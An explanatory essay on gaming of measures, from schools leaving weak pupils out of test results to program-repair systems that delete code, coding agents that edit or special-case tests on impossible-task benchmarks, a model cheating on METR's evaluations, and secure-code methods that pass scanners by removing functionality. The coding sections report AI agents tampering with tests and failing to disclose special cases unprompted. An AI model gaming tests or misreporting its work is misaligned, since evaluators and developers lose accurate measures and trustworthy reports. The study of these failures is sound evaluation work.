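In September 1996 Chicago announced that it would put elementary schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils read at the national norm for their grade. It first put 71 of its 475 elementary schools on probation. The scores of pupils in special education did not count. Cohen (2007), in *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement*, reports that the number of pupils in special education grew by fewer than 1,000 in the three years before the policy and by nearly 10,000 in the three years after.

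The economist Brian Jacob estimated how much of the rise was due to the policy, allowing for pupils' earlier scores and the trend before 1996. He found that by 1998 the policy had increased the share of pupils in special education by one to three percentage points in the grades he studied. Among sixth-graders with low earlier scores, placements rose by about half in the weakest schools and a third in the middling ones. They did not rise in the strongest schools, which were in no danger of probation.

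In *High Stakes in Chicago*, his summary for Education Next, Jacob writes that special education placement can explain only a small fraction of the rise in Chicago's test scores. He did not conclude that leaving pupils out was the main cause. His results were similar when he included every pupil who took the test, whether or not the score counted, but this check excludes the roughly 10% who took no test at all.

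Leaving a pupil out of the score can also help the pupil. Cohen used differences in schools' incentives to study low achievers who were placed in special education because their school stood to gain. Placement made them less likely to miss school or later drop out of high school, though the effect on their grades was unclear. Unlike deleting a reading, placing these pupils in special education gave them extra teaching. But Figlio and Getzler point out that many states limit the number of pupils per special education teacher, so a child placed to raise the school's rating may take the place of one who needs it more.

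### Suspensions in test week

Unlike a disability label, which can follow a child for years, a suspension can remove a pupil for only the days of testing. *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (University of Florida, 2006) explains that a pupil on a long suspension is more likely to miss both the exam and the make-up dates.

Figlio studied 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools over four years. According to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006), each incident led to the suspension of two pupils, so he could compare their punishments for the same event. Lower-achieving pupils were suspended for an average of 2.35 days and higher-achieving ones for 1.91. The gap grew substantially around the tests, and only in the grades whose results counted. Prejudice or worse disciplinary records could explain a gap, but they should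 matter just as much in other months and other grades.

The comparison can't show that any particular head teacher lengthened a suspension to keep a pupil from the test. Figlio went further and said that schools had tried to "game the system". Jay Greene, an education professor who had also studied accountability in Florida, told Education Week that the study was valid but the effects were relatively minimal.

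According to Figlio and Getzler, an earlier version of the study found that low performers received fewer and shorter suspensions in the "cram period" before the tests. The two findings are compatible, because a school that cared only about its results would want weak pupils in class while there was still time to prepare them, but might want the weakest to be absent during the tests.

Florida's education department replied that excluding low achievers no longer helped schools, because the state had based rewards on improvement since 2002. But if the state averages pupils' gains, a school would still benefit from leaving out a child who is making little progress, although leaving out one with low scores but good progress would hurt it.

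### Studies that found little or no exclusion

Not every study found that testing led schools to exclude pupils. Cullen and Reback report that Hanushek and Raymond compared states over time and found no relationship between strong accountability policies and special education rates after allowing for each state's trend. Special education was growing across the country anyway, so their result is a reason not to blame tests for every rise. It doesn't contradict the Texas or Chicago findings, because a shift of a few points in schools near a threshold could easily be too small to detect in a statewide average.

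Schools can also keep pupils from a test by holding them back in an untested grade. Haney reported that Texas schools were holding back more minority pupils, but Carnoy and colleagues showed that the trend had begun before the ratings. In Chicago, by contrast, Jacob found that more pupils repeated untested grades after the policy, but he found no sign that it had made elementary pupils more likely to leave the city's public schools.

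Overall exemptions in Texas fell after 1995, mainly because the state tightened the rule on pupils who had moved. Together, the studies indicate that some schools left out more pupils when they stood to gain by it, usually raising the share left out by a few percentage points or less. Where researchers have checked, these extra exclusions account for a small part of the improvement in scores.

### El Paso

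A court case in El Paso, Texas, established intent, which these studies could only infer. Lorenzo Garcia ran the city's 64,000-pupil school district from 2006 until his arrest in August 2011. Samuels (2012) reports in *Texas Superintendent Admits to Doctoring Test Scores, Pocketing Bonuses* that Garcia admitted conspiring with his deputies to keep some tenth-graders from taking the state tests.

The district first gave pupils a practice test to identify those likely to fail, according to ABC13's *Ex-El Paso schools leader Lorenzo Garcia sent to halfway house* (2014). Teachers could have used the results to see who needed help, but the district used them to choose whom to remove. Fox News' *Texas school superintendent gets 42 months for test scandal* describes staff holding some pupils back in ninth grade, pressing some to drop out and take a high-school equivalency exam elsewhere, and threatening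 others with fines for living outside the district.

CBS News' *Ex-Texas school chief gets 3.5 years for test fraud* reports that hundreds of pupils were affected. Officials believed that standards had risen, and the district received more federal money as a result. Garcia also received bonuses for the scores. In June 2012 he pleaded guilty to two fraud counts, one over the tests and the other over an unrelated contract. That October a judge gave him two concurrent prison sentences of three and a half years and fined him $56,500. The fine was the exact amount of his test-score bonus, according to Bangor Daily News' *Test scandal gets ex school chief 3 years in prison* (2012). Court documents indicated that at least six other people had helped him. The Texas education agency put the district on probation.

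The El Paso case shows that exclusion can be much worse for pupils than it was in Chicago, where children left out of the results at least received extra teaching. Teenagers whom the El Paso district pushed out of school lost their schooling. The case doesn't show how common such schemes are.

### Off-rolling in England

Schools in England can have a similar incentive to remove pupils before GCSEs, the exams that most pupils take at 16. The performance tables count the pupils on a school's register in January of the exam year, so a pupil who leaves before then no longer affects the school's results.

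Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, defines off-rolling as removing a pupil from the register without a permanent exclusion, when the removal is mainly in the school's interests rather than the pupil's. It includes pressuring parents to withdraw a child, for instance to be taught at home. On paper this can look like the family's own decision.

The definition depends on whose interests the removal served, which a register doesn't record. Figures for pupils who leave a school's register before their exams therefore include those whose families moved house or really did prefer home education, as well as those the school pushed out. An unusually high number of departures is a reason for inspectors to ask questions.

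### The 95% rule

The United States tried to limit exclusion with the No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002 and required schools to test at least 95% of pupils in the tested grades. The act also counted pupils with disabilities in the results, both as part of the whole school and as a group with its own target.

This was a separate condition, however, and did not change how states calculated the percentage of proficient pupils. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced the law in 2015, kept the requirement and put a floor under the denominator:

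Proficiency rate = proficient pupils / the larger of (pupils tested, 95% of pupils who should be tested)

Take a school with 100 pupils, of whom 60 are proficient.

| What happens | Rate among those tested | Rate with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 take the test | 60 / 100 = 60% | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Five who are not proficient miss it | 60 / 95 = 63.2% | 60 / 95 = 63.2% |
| Twenty who are not proficient miss it | 60 / 80 = 75% | 60 / 95 = 63.2% |
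| Twenty miss it, 12 of them proficient | 48 / 80 = 60% | 48 / 95 = 50.5% |

Leaving out 20 pupils who are not proficient raises the rate by 15 points without the floor and by 3.2 points with it. The entire 3.2-point gain comes from the first five pupils left out.

The last row shows how the rule penalises a school that has excluded nobody. If many parents refuse to let their children take the test, the absent pupils are likely to include some who would have passed, but the floor counts most of them as failures. The school's rate falls by almost ten points although its pupils know as much as before. Cullen and Reback mention a related objection, that the participation requirement puts schools with many high-needs pupils at a disadvantage. They thought that might be worth accepting to reduce gaming.

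Beyond the calculation, states largely decide how to enforce the 95% participation requirement. Federal law requires each state to explain how it takes lower participation into account, but doesn't prescribe a penalty. It also leaves in place state laws that let parents refuse the tests. Schools that fall well short of 95% can therefore face quite different consequences depending on their state.

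The rule stops a school from turning a poor result into a good one, but a school just below a threshold can still get over it by leaving out up to 5% of its pupils. The Texas school that expected 68% and needed 70% had to leave out only three pupils in a hundred, which the floor would allow.

Figlio and Getzler foresaw that schools could game results in other ways once disabled pupils' scores counted. Pupils with a disability label may get accommodations such as extra time, which can raise almost anyone's score, so a school may still gain by labelling a weak pupil who doesn't need it. A school whose disabled pupils are likely to miss their target can also add what they call "ringers", such as high achievers with mild dyslexia who would not otherwise have been labelled. Both methods keep every pupil in the results but change which pupils are counted as disabled.

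The rule's most serious gap is that it applies only to pupils the school still lists in a tested grade. No Child Left Behind was already in force when El Paso held pupils back in ninth grade and pushed others out. Those pupils were not on the list of tenth-graders, so their absence from the exam did not lower the district's participation rate. The floor added in 2015 would not have counted them either. Fixing the denominator can work for many kinds of scores, but it protects only those who are on the list when someone draws it up. Catching what happened in El Paso would have required comparing the tenth-grade list with the previous year's ninth-graders and finding out where the missing pupils had gone.

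## Program repair that deletes code and coding agents that alter tests

Software that repairs or writes other software can sometimes both remove code that would fail a test and rewrite the test itself. Programmers check a program with a test suite, a set of short programs that run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite is an automated checker, like a security scanner, and it measures only the behaviour that its tests exercise.

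In automated program repair, a search program makes small changes to faulty code and runs the test suite on each new version until one passes every test. Researchers want the resulting change, called a patch, to remove the fault, but the search depends only on the test results.

Suppose an image viewer has a safety check that is too strict and rejects some valid files. One of the viewer's 20 tests opens such a file and fails, and the other 19 never trigger the check. All 20 tests would pass if the check were either corrected or deleted, but deleting it would also let the viewer open dangerous files. Deletion is easier for an automated search to find because it needs no new code.

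### What the early systems repaired

GenProg, an early program repair system, searches for fixes by simulated evolution. It makes many altered copies of a program, and those that pass more tests are more likely to be used to make the next round of copies. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in open-source programs. The developers of two related systems reported that RSRepair had fixed 24 of 24 defects and AE had fixed 54 of 105.

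In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches behind these claims. They called a patch "plausible" if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and "correct" if it removed the defect.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
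| Plausible | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible and equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |

About 69% of the patches were reported as passing test suites that they actually failed, because many of the tests didn't check the output. For libtiff, a library for handling image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, with zero meaning no error. A patched program could therefore produce the wrong image and still pass. For the programming language PHP, the test script ran on the patched version of PHP, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success.

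Of the 181 plausible patches, 163 (90%) had the same effect as a single change that either deletes a line or block of code or adds an early exit to skip the rest of a function. Only 12 of all 588 patches were correct. GenProg's five correct patches fixed two defects, far fewer than the 55 reported.

Some of the deletions did harm. The patches for one libtiff defect removed a check on the size of numbers, reopening a security hole that a remote attacker could use to run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs, such as decompressing files. In a typical case, the test suite had one test for the broken part of a feature and none for the part that worked. A human programmer knows what the feature is for and would not remove it, so a suite that is good enough to check human repairs can be too weak to check patches found by automated search.

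The GenProg developers had chosen the 105 defects themselves, so the critics could not have picked unusually hard ones. But 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes to what a program did, with no fault to repair. Qi and colleagues also expected deletion to work less well where tests cover the faulty feature more thoroughly.

### Kali, a system that only deletes

Because so many patches amounted to deletion, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair system that only deletes. Kali can remove a statement or block, force a condition to be always true or always false so that one branch never runs, or insert a return so that the program skips the rest of a function. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be related to the defect, tries these changes on the top 500, and accepts a patch if the program passes every test in the suite.

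On the same 105 defects, Kali and AE each found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. Kali had at most 1,700 possible patches to try for each defect it patched, and it typically found a plausible one within tens of minutes.

Deletion was the right repair, or close to it, for the three defects that Kali fixed correctly. For two of them, the developers' own fix also just deleted a conditional statement. Kali's patches for the other 24 defects passed every test but were wrong. Qi and colleagues did not recommend using Kali to produce repairs, though its wrong patches often identified the line or function that the developers had changed. Kali is also useful for comparison. If a system that can only delete code scores as well as one that can also add it, the score is no evidence that the second system can do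 more than delete.

Qi and colleagues then examined whether better tests would help GenProg. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the defects for which it had produced incorrect patches. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, GenProg produced no patches.

One possible reason is that the correct patch was rarely among the changes GenProg could make. Another is that most defects had only one failing test. A partial repair then scores no better than the original program, so the score can't guide the search toward a full repair.

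### The empty list and the deleted answers

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by researchers who work with simulated evolution, describes two simpler cases. In one, MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. The program would have failed a test that checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input.

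In the other, researchers scored candidate programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the text files when it ran, leaving its own faulty code unchanged. With nothing to compare against, the test function gave full marks to that candidate and all the others.

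Lehman and colleagues report that researchers eventually got working programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour, which is a better outcome than GenProg's on the harder defects in the 2015 study.

Repair researchers have since moved on from these systems, working to widen the range of possible changes and to choose better among the patches that pass. SPR could in principle generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and its first patch to pass the tests was correct for 12 of them. Prophet, which learned from successful human patches which kinds of change to prefer, raised the second figure to 14. Long and Rinard, who co-wrote the 2015 study, built both systems, so the comparison with GenProg is their own. The 2025 programme of ISSTA, a software-testing conference, listed the study by Qi and colleagues for its Most Influential Paper talk.

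### Coding agents on impossible tasks

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and correct its work over many steps. Developers often let it run the test suite, and it may be able to edit the tests too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for such agents, distinguishes "test-oracle tampering", which includes changing assertions, skips or expected results, from "visible-test overfitting", in which the agent tailors its code to the tests it can see. Deleting a failing test is tampering. Overfitting includes special-casing, where the code checks for a test's input and returns the expected answer without solving the general problem.

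It is often hard to tell whether an agent earned a pass, so Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made tasks that no honest solution could pass. They adapted tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench (problems from real software projects) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles). In the "one-off" version of each task, they changed the expected result of one test so that it contradicted the written specification. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted another. They told the models to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

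OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The models' methods varied more than their pass rates. Among the conflicting SWE-bench passes that a language model classified, over 79% of those by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased tests, changed how the program compared values, or made it return different outputs for the same input on successive calls.

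These models are now more than a year old. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran newer ones on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). Every pass was on a one-off task and used special-casing. The models could edit the tests, but none left an edited test behind.

In 16 of the 55 cheating runs, the model wrote the special case into its first version, before running any tests. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the model disclosed the special case in all 55 runs. Sonnet and Opus did not mention it unprompted in any of their 52 cheating runs. A developer who looked only at the test results would have seen an ordinary pass.

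A model that often cheats on impossible tasks may not cheat as often on real ones. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) point out in *EvilGenie* that a developer may want a model to correct a test that is plainly wrong. In ImpossibleBench, however, doing so broke an explicit instruction.

### Solvable tasks and ordinary work

Gabor and colleagues tested coding agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which had a legitimate solution. They left the test files editable and held out some test cases. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%. Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never hard-coded answers, but it modified the test file in 0.7% of cases and deleted it in 3.4%.

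Gemini's deletions did not improve its score, because it removed the test file only after its program had passed, and the program was correct each time. Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training in which the model learned to remove its own temporary files. A deleted test is therefore not enough to show that a model gamed the score.

On the other nine problems, the tests wrongly rejected some valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast suggests that faulty tests encourage cheating.

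Two more recent sources found little test tampering, or few unearned passes of any kind, in less artificial settings. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of programming work. The agents edited test files in 445 steps, which was expected because the tasks asked for new tests. They removed 101 lines that checked a result, but they added no instructions to skip tests, and their versions of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

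*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports how often models passed standard benchmarks without earning it, by any method. GPT-6 Astra did so in 4 of 96 cases on SWE-Bench Pro and in none of 68 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 48 cases on SWE Atlas TW, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%.

Large projects may be a harder case. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file reader to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while a second, hidden set combined the same features as a real user would. The measure was:

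Gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's gap was still about 43 to 48 points. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply stored the answers to the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to make the features work together will also have a gap. This may explain why weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, while stronger models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench. Weaker models make more honest mistakes, and passing an impossible test takes some skill. Whether the gap came from cheating or honest mistakes, the visible tests overstated how well the program worked.

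### One model with three results

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than the rest of the measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

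METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using any strategy that the task disallows. In its examples, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found hidden code that revealed the answer, and did not need to delete anything.

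| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and runs. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. That rule may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting runs with cheating as successes rewards the cheating.

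Leaving the runs out gives a higher success rate than counting them as failures, just as leaving out weak pupils raises a school's pass rate, so it is not a neutral compromise. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the post under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

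### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce cheating. The last row of this table comes from Ghosh and the others from Zhong and colleagues.

| Remedy | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after | Cost to honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Several models, SWE-bench | Varied by model | Near zero | Lower scores on the normal tasks |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% | No significant change |
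| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% | Not reported |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% | Small fall |
| One submission instead of several | Average of all models, conflicting SWE-bench | 38% | 33% | Normal pass rate falls from 83% to 80% |
| A sentence forbidding special-casing | Sonnet 5.5, one-off LiveCodeBench | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 | None measured |

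Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but their effect depends on the model and the task. The strict prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on puzzles, but o3 still cheated on 33% of them with the same prompt, which also helped much less on real software projects. The option to stop worked well for OpenAI's models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The content of the instruction may matter less than expected. Ghosh also tried telling Sonnet 5.5 that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, that a person would review the work, or only that the session was recorded. The number of cheating runs fell from 22 to 8, 6 and 6, respectively. All the results come from one author's tests of one model on 60 puzzles, so they may not carry over to larger projects.

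Models can also ignore a clear prohibition when breaking it is easy. *ProgramBench* (2026) required models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the researchers gave them internet access but told them not to cheat, a panel of language-model judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for cheating among the three stronger models. Most violations involved looking up the original source code, which would have been impossible without internet access.

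Making tests read-only reduces honest performance less than hiding them. In ImpossibleBench, agents could still read the tests, but the researchers restored the original files before scoring. Agents then gained nothing from editing tests, which had been Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, and honest performance recovered. The restriction did not stop special-casing, which doesn't require changing the tests. Some benchmarks already restore test files before scoring. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, notes that weakening a graded test has almost no effect because the scoring process overwrites the file.

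A compromise is to let the agent see some tests and score its program on others. A program that just stores the answers to the visible tests will usually fail the rest. But Gabor and colleagues found three Claude Code solutions that passed both sets without solving the general problem, and some legitimate programs that failed a hidden test because they missed an unusual case or ran too slowly. Their language-model judges did better on these short puzzles. But on SWE-bench's larger projects, the judges in ImpossibleBench caught only 42–65% of cheating, partly because they accepted plausible excuses such as compatibility with older versions.

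Tests that an agent can't alter may still miss wrong solutions. SWE-bench normally hides the tests it uses for grading. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 Opus's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 74.4% to 58.0% when stronger tests replaced the standard ones. If the added tests are sound, more than a fifth of the solutions that had passed were wrong. Like most of GenProg's plausible patches, they had passed because the tests didn't cover enough of what the program was supposed to do.

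## Code that passes a security scanner because it does less

A program that does nothing will fail most test suites, because the tests expect some output, but it will pass most security scans. Researchers often use a static analyser, a program that checks code for known weaknesses without running it, to score the security of code written by language models. Code counts as secure if it matches none of the analyser's rules, many of which correspond to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that make software vulnerable.

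*The Language of Security* (2026), for example, labels a piece of code vulnerable if GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, detects at least one weakness. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) uses a different analyser to track code over several rounds of revision, and counts a "repair" whenever the verdict changes from insecure to secure. Emptying a faulty function would be a vacuous pass under both definitions, counted as secure code under the first and as a repair under the second.

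### Secure programs that do not work

Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, retested SVEN, then a leading method for making a model write secure code. SVEN adds a small trained component that steers the model towards secure code. Its developers had scored it by:

Security rate = secure programs / different programs that compile

This rate doesn't measure whether a program works. Fu and colleagues therefore built CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 programming tasks in Python, C and C++, each with tests that check whether the code works. They ran two analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, and counted a program as secure only if neither found a weakness. Their main measure was the share of programs that were both secure and working.

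| Measure | CodeGen-2.7B alone | With SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| Programs that work | 49.9% | 43.0% |
| Programs that work and are secure | 26.1% | 29.1% |

SVEN raised the security rate by 18 points, but it raised the share of programs that were both secure and working by only three. In one task, the model had to write code that checks whether a web address responds, but it added only comments. In another, greeting a named visitor on a web page, SVEN's security rate was 100%, compared with 23% for the unmodified model. But only 4% of SVEN's programs were both secure and working, compared with 18% of the unmodified model's.

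The drop from 71.9% to 29.1% exaggerates the effect of useless code, because the two measures also count programs differently. The security rate counts duplicates once, so nine identical vulnerable programs and one secure one give a rate of 50%. Comparing the two models on the joint measure is fairer, and SVEN still scores slightly higher.

### What the security methods removed

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested four methods on more than 2,300 Python tasks. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model on examples of secure and vulnerable code. Constrained decoding, proposed by Fu and colleagues, forces the output to include or avoid certain phrases, such as the name of a safe function. PromSec works like the web repair loops, except that it revises the prompt as well as the code and continues until an analyser finds no more problems.

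The researchers applied these methods to five small open models, though not every method suited every model, and tried PromSec on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as well. They checked all the programs with functional tests and with three analysers, CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit. The results for PromSec on one of the two task collections, BigCodeBench, were:

| Share of programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | With PromSec | GPT-4o | With PromSec |
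|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL finds nothing | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Bearer finds nothing | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| Bandit finds nothing | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Pass all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| Pass the tests and all three analysers | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |

PromSec raised the security score of GPT-3.5 Turbo's code by about nine points when Bearer or Bandit alone judged it. When the code also had to work, the score fell by nearly eight points. On the open models, every method except constrained decoding lowered the joint score for security and function on these tasks. Constrained decoding raised it for two models and lowered it for two others, although the researchers had specified in advance which weaknesses to avoid.

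To find out why, Dai and colleagues read the programs that had changed from working but vulnerable to secure but broken, using DeepSeek-Coder as their example. Going by the published percentages, the model had written 146 working but vulnerable programs before the researchers applied any method.

| Method | Became secure but stopped working | Of these, vulnerable code simply removed |
|---|---|---|
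| SVEN | 69 | 52 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 21 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 |

Removal accounts for 143 of the 183 cases, or 78%. The output was nonsense in eight others, such as the word "task" repeated, and code for something else in nine. In one case of removal, the task was to create a set of files with a random number in each. The original program worked but used unsafe file paths in three places. After constrained decoding, only the import lines and the function's header remained.

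PromSec had the highest share of removals, at 92%, and it is the only one of the four that keeps revising until an analyser finds nothing. This is consistent with deletion being a shortcut to a clean result, though a comparison of four methods can't prove it. Removal doesn't explain all the damage, because the methods also broke between 28% and 70% of the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had worked and had no reported weakness to remove. They seem to have made the model worse at programming in general. Dai and colleagues chose small and older models to match earlier studies, and newer models may lose less of their ability.

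### What a clean scan is worth

CodeQL gave nearly every program in the study a clean result, whichever method had produced it. The researchers then checked a sample of SVEN's programs by hand and judged 21 of them vulnerable. CodeQL had missed 19 of these, Bandit 18 and Bearer 12. Llama 3.3, one of two language models they tried as judges, found all 21, but only because it called every program in the sample vulnerable.

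*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) similarly reports that CodeQL detected 7 of the 81 applicable vulnerabilities in a Java benchmark, or 8.6%. Analysers also flag secure code as insecure. In *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a CodeQL rule on checking web addresses misses two insecure versions of a check and flags a secure one.

Researchers still use CodeQL because it can process thousands of programs the same way. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) uses it but does not treat its results as proof of security, and adds CodeGuard+ as a second check.

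### Attacking the program

The alternative is to run the program and attack it. CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 119 tasks in five languages. Each task has functional tests and a security test, which runs the same program on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

Peng and colleagues used CWEval to retest SafeCoder on CodeLlama-7B. SafeCoder's developers had measured security and function on separate tasks, and found much safer code with no loss of function. On CWEval, the share of working programs fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the share both working and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all. Ordinary programming puzzles rarely need such code, so the separate functional tests would not have revealed the loss.

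The newest CWEval results are from October 2026. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran 32 models and collected 380,800 programs. They focus on a gap:

Gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 94% of the Gemini model's programs worked, and about 66% were also secure. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is two years older, the figures were 69% and 38%. Security improved a great deal, but function improved almost as much, so the gap hardly changed. The benchmark is older than most of these models, so some of them may have been trained on its tasks.

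The gap would be a poor target because deleting code can shrink it too. Take 100 programs, of which 94 work and 66 are also secure. If the model replaced the 28 working but insecure programs with empty functions, 66 would work, all 66 would be secure and the gap would be zero. The joint score would still be 66%. Santos de Moura and colleagues report the gap alongside both of the shares it comes from, so readers could see if this had happened. They note, for example, that the small model GLM 4.7 Flash has almost the same gap as its larger counterpart only because it is worse on both shares.

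CWEval's tasks are single functions, while *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks that each ask for the whole server side of a web application. Only 62% of the applications written by the best model, OpenAI's o1, passed the functional tests. *BaxBench* reports that attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working applications.

Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* gives more recent figures for coding agents. The coding tool Cursor, running GPT-5.5, had the top security score at 24.0% and scored 84.9% for function. Endor Labs sells security software, so it benefits from low scores, and its tasks differ from those in the academic benchmarks.

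### A file upload, repaired twice

In path traversal, an attacker supplies a file name that leads out of the intended folder. It is still a common fault: in all but two of the newest models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, at least half the working programs for tasks of this kind were insecure. Suppose a website saves visitors' files with this function:

```python
def save_upload(folder, name, data):
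    path = os.path.join(folder, name)
    with open(path, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
```

A visitor who names a file `../settings.py` can overwrite the site's settings. One repair validates the path before writing anything:

```python
def save_upload(folder, name, data):
    base = os.path.realpath(folder)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
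        raise ValueError("File is outside the upload folder")
    with open(path, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
```

The other drops the upload:

```python
def save_upload(folder, name, data):
    return None
```

Assume the scanner flags the original code and recognises the validation. The functional test saves `report.pdf` and checks that it is in the folder. The attack test tries `../settings.py` and checks that nothing outside the folder has changed.

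| Version | Scanner alone | Functional test | Attack test | Joint measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| Path validated | 1 | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| Upload dropped | 1 | Fail | Pass | 0 |

The scanner gives the two repairs the same score. If it failed to recognise the validation, as happened with the secure address check, it would score the useless version higher. Only the functional test distinguishes the two repairs. Replacing the scanner with a real attack wouldn't help by itself, because the useless version writes nothing and so can't write to the wrong place.

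A more lenient joint measure can let some of the shortcut back in. Dai and colleagues propose one that gives partial credit to secure programs:

Score = (e^p − 1) / (e − 1)

Here p is the share of functional tests passed, and a program with a weakness scores zero. Suppose the upload has four functional tests, one of which checks that saving a file leaves the other files in the folder unchanged. The version with the upload removed passes only that test, because it saves nothing, so p is 0.25 and the score is about 0.17. The original passes all four tests but is vulnerable, so it scores zero.

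### When removal is the right repair

That ranking may be reasonable. An upload form that lets a stranger overwrite the site's settings could do far more harm than one that saves nothing. Security engineers often remove features because nobody can attack code that is no longer there. If the site's visitors no longer use the upload form, removing it is a better fix than validating the path.

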